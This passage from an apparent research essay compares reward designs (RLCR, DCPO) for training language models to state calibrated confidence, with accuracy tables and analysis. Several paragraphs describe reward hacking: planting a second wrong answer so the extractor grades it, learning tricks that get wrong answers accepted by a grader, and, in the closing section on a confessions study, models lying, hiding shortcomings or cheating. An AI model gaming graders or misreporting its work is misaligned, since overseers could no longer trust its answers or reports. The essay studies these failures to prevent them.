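|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Damani and colleagues | 63.0% | 62.1% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Damani and colleagues | 72.9% | 72.7% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Damani and colleagues | 62.7% | 61.8% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Ma and colleagues | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | Ma and colleagues | 64.3% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
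| Qwen3-8B, code | Ma and colleagues | 51.4% | 48.2% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Li and colleagues | – | 49.0% | 49.9% |

Damani and colleagues found that the combined reward lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, whereas Ma and colleagues found a loss of three to five points. Part of the larger loss may arise because the model trained only on correctness was asked for just an answer. It scored 60.4% that way, but 57.4%, less than a point above RLCR, when Ma and colleagues also asked it to state a confidence. But DCPO's model also stated a confidence and reached 60.8%, so the extra request can't explain DCPO's lead over RLCR.

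Chance could explain some of that lead. About three fifths of it comes from the two AIME competitions, which have just 30 problems each. Accuracy also varied from 58.7% to 61.1% when Ma and colleagues changed only the mixture in the confidence target, a change that should not directly affect the answers. But the combined reward also did worse with the larger model and on code, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

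Question difficulty fits the pattern better. RLCR and DCPO both scored 90.2% on the easier MATH-500 problems, but on AIME 2024 RLCR scored 32.8% and DCPO 41.6%. Even the MATH problems are hard for the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and on them RLCR scored 28.8% and DCPO 36.5%. The small advantage of 2q should hurt most on hard questions. But if Ma and colleagues divided RLCR's rewards by the group's standard deviation, that would have restored much of the advantage in groups with similar confidence reports. They also used smaller groups than Damani and colleagues. No experiment has varied difficulty, division and group size one at a time, so the accuracy loss may be avoidable without separating the rewards.

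### What separate rewards leave open

Masking a reward doesn't isolate the answer completely, because the same weights produce the answer and the confidence. An update that lowers the probability of "0.95" after an answer can also change the next answer. Training no longer favors such changes for making the answer easier to forecast, so they should be closer to random damage than to deliberate failure, but they can still reduce accuracy. When Ma and colleagues calibrated their model off-policy, instead of on responses it generated as it trained, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.3%. They attribute the drop to interference with reasoning the model had already learned.

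Developers could remove this side effect by keeping the original weights fixed for the answer and training a separate copy to report confidence. They would then have to store and run extra weights, and retrain the copy whenever the answering model changed.

Reasoning is harder to assign to one reward, because it affects both the answer and the confidence. DCPO trains it only for correctness, so the model gets no reward for noting a doubt that would improve the confidence report but not the answer. Such notes can be useful. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a model's response whether its answer was right. The smaller classifiers did better with RLCR responses, with the stated confidence removed, than with responses from a model trained only for correctness. The largest classifier, with 7 billion parameters, did about equally well with both.

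If the confidence reward also trains the reasoning, the model can learn to look for such doubts, but the reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is sound. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper scoring rules as rewards for forecasting outside events, and all five depend only on the final probability and the outcome.

Masking the reasoning may also help a model that forecasts outside events, even though such a model can't make its forecast true by failing. An event with a 70% chance doesn't happen 30% of the time, and the reward then favours reasoning that argued against it, even if the argument was bad. With few outcomes to learn from, the model may learn to rationalise whatever happened. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) suggests that gradient masking or rewards that take similar situations into account may reduce this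 problem, although grouping situations by similarity adds its own noise. Masking has a drawback here too, since it also stops the model from using outcomes to learn which evidence to look for.

The graded answer also has to come from the answer segment. Suppose the confidence reward trains a written analysis after the answer, and the extractor uses the last valid answer field in the response. The model could then write a second, wrong answer in its analysis and report a confidence of 0. The reward would reinforce this even though the first answer's tokens were masked. Recording the label before the analysis begins, as in *Rewarding Doubt*, prevents this.

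Separate rewards don't correct grader errors either. The model still scores best by reporting the probability that the grader will accept its answer, and a wrong answer that the grader accepts still earns a point. Under RLCR, once the model has learned a trick that reliably gets wrong answers accepted, the confidence term adds to the reward for using it. Separate rewards prevent this, but they leave the model with the usual incentive to guess, because an answer that admits ignorance earns nothing.

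OpenAI has applied the same principle to a model's reports about its own conduct. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), its researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking to report, when asked after answering, whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded this "confession" only for honesty, and that reward did not affect the reward for the answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting that it had cheated. The model often confessed when it had lied or left out a shortcoming in its answer, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. Confessions are not scored with a proper scoring rule, because a judge must decide whether a written account is true. The method therefore relies on the model finding it easier to admit a fault than to write a false account that the judge would accept.
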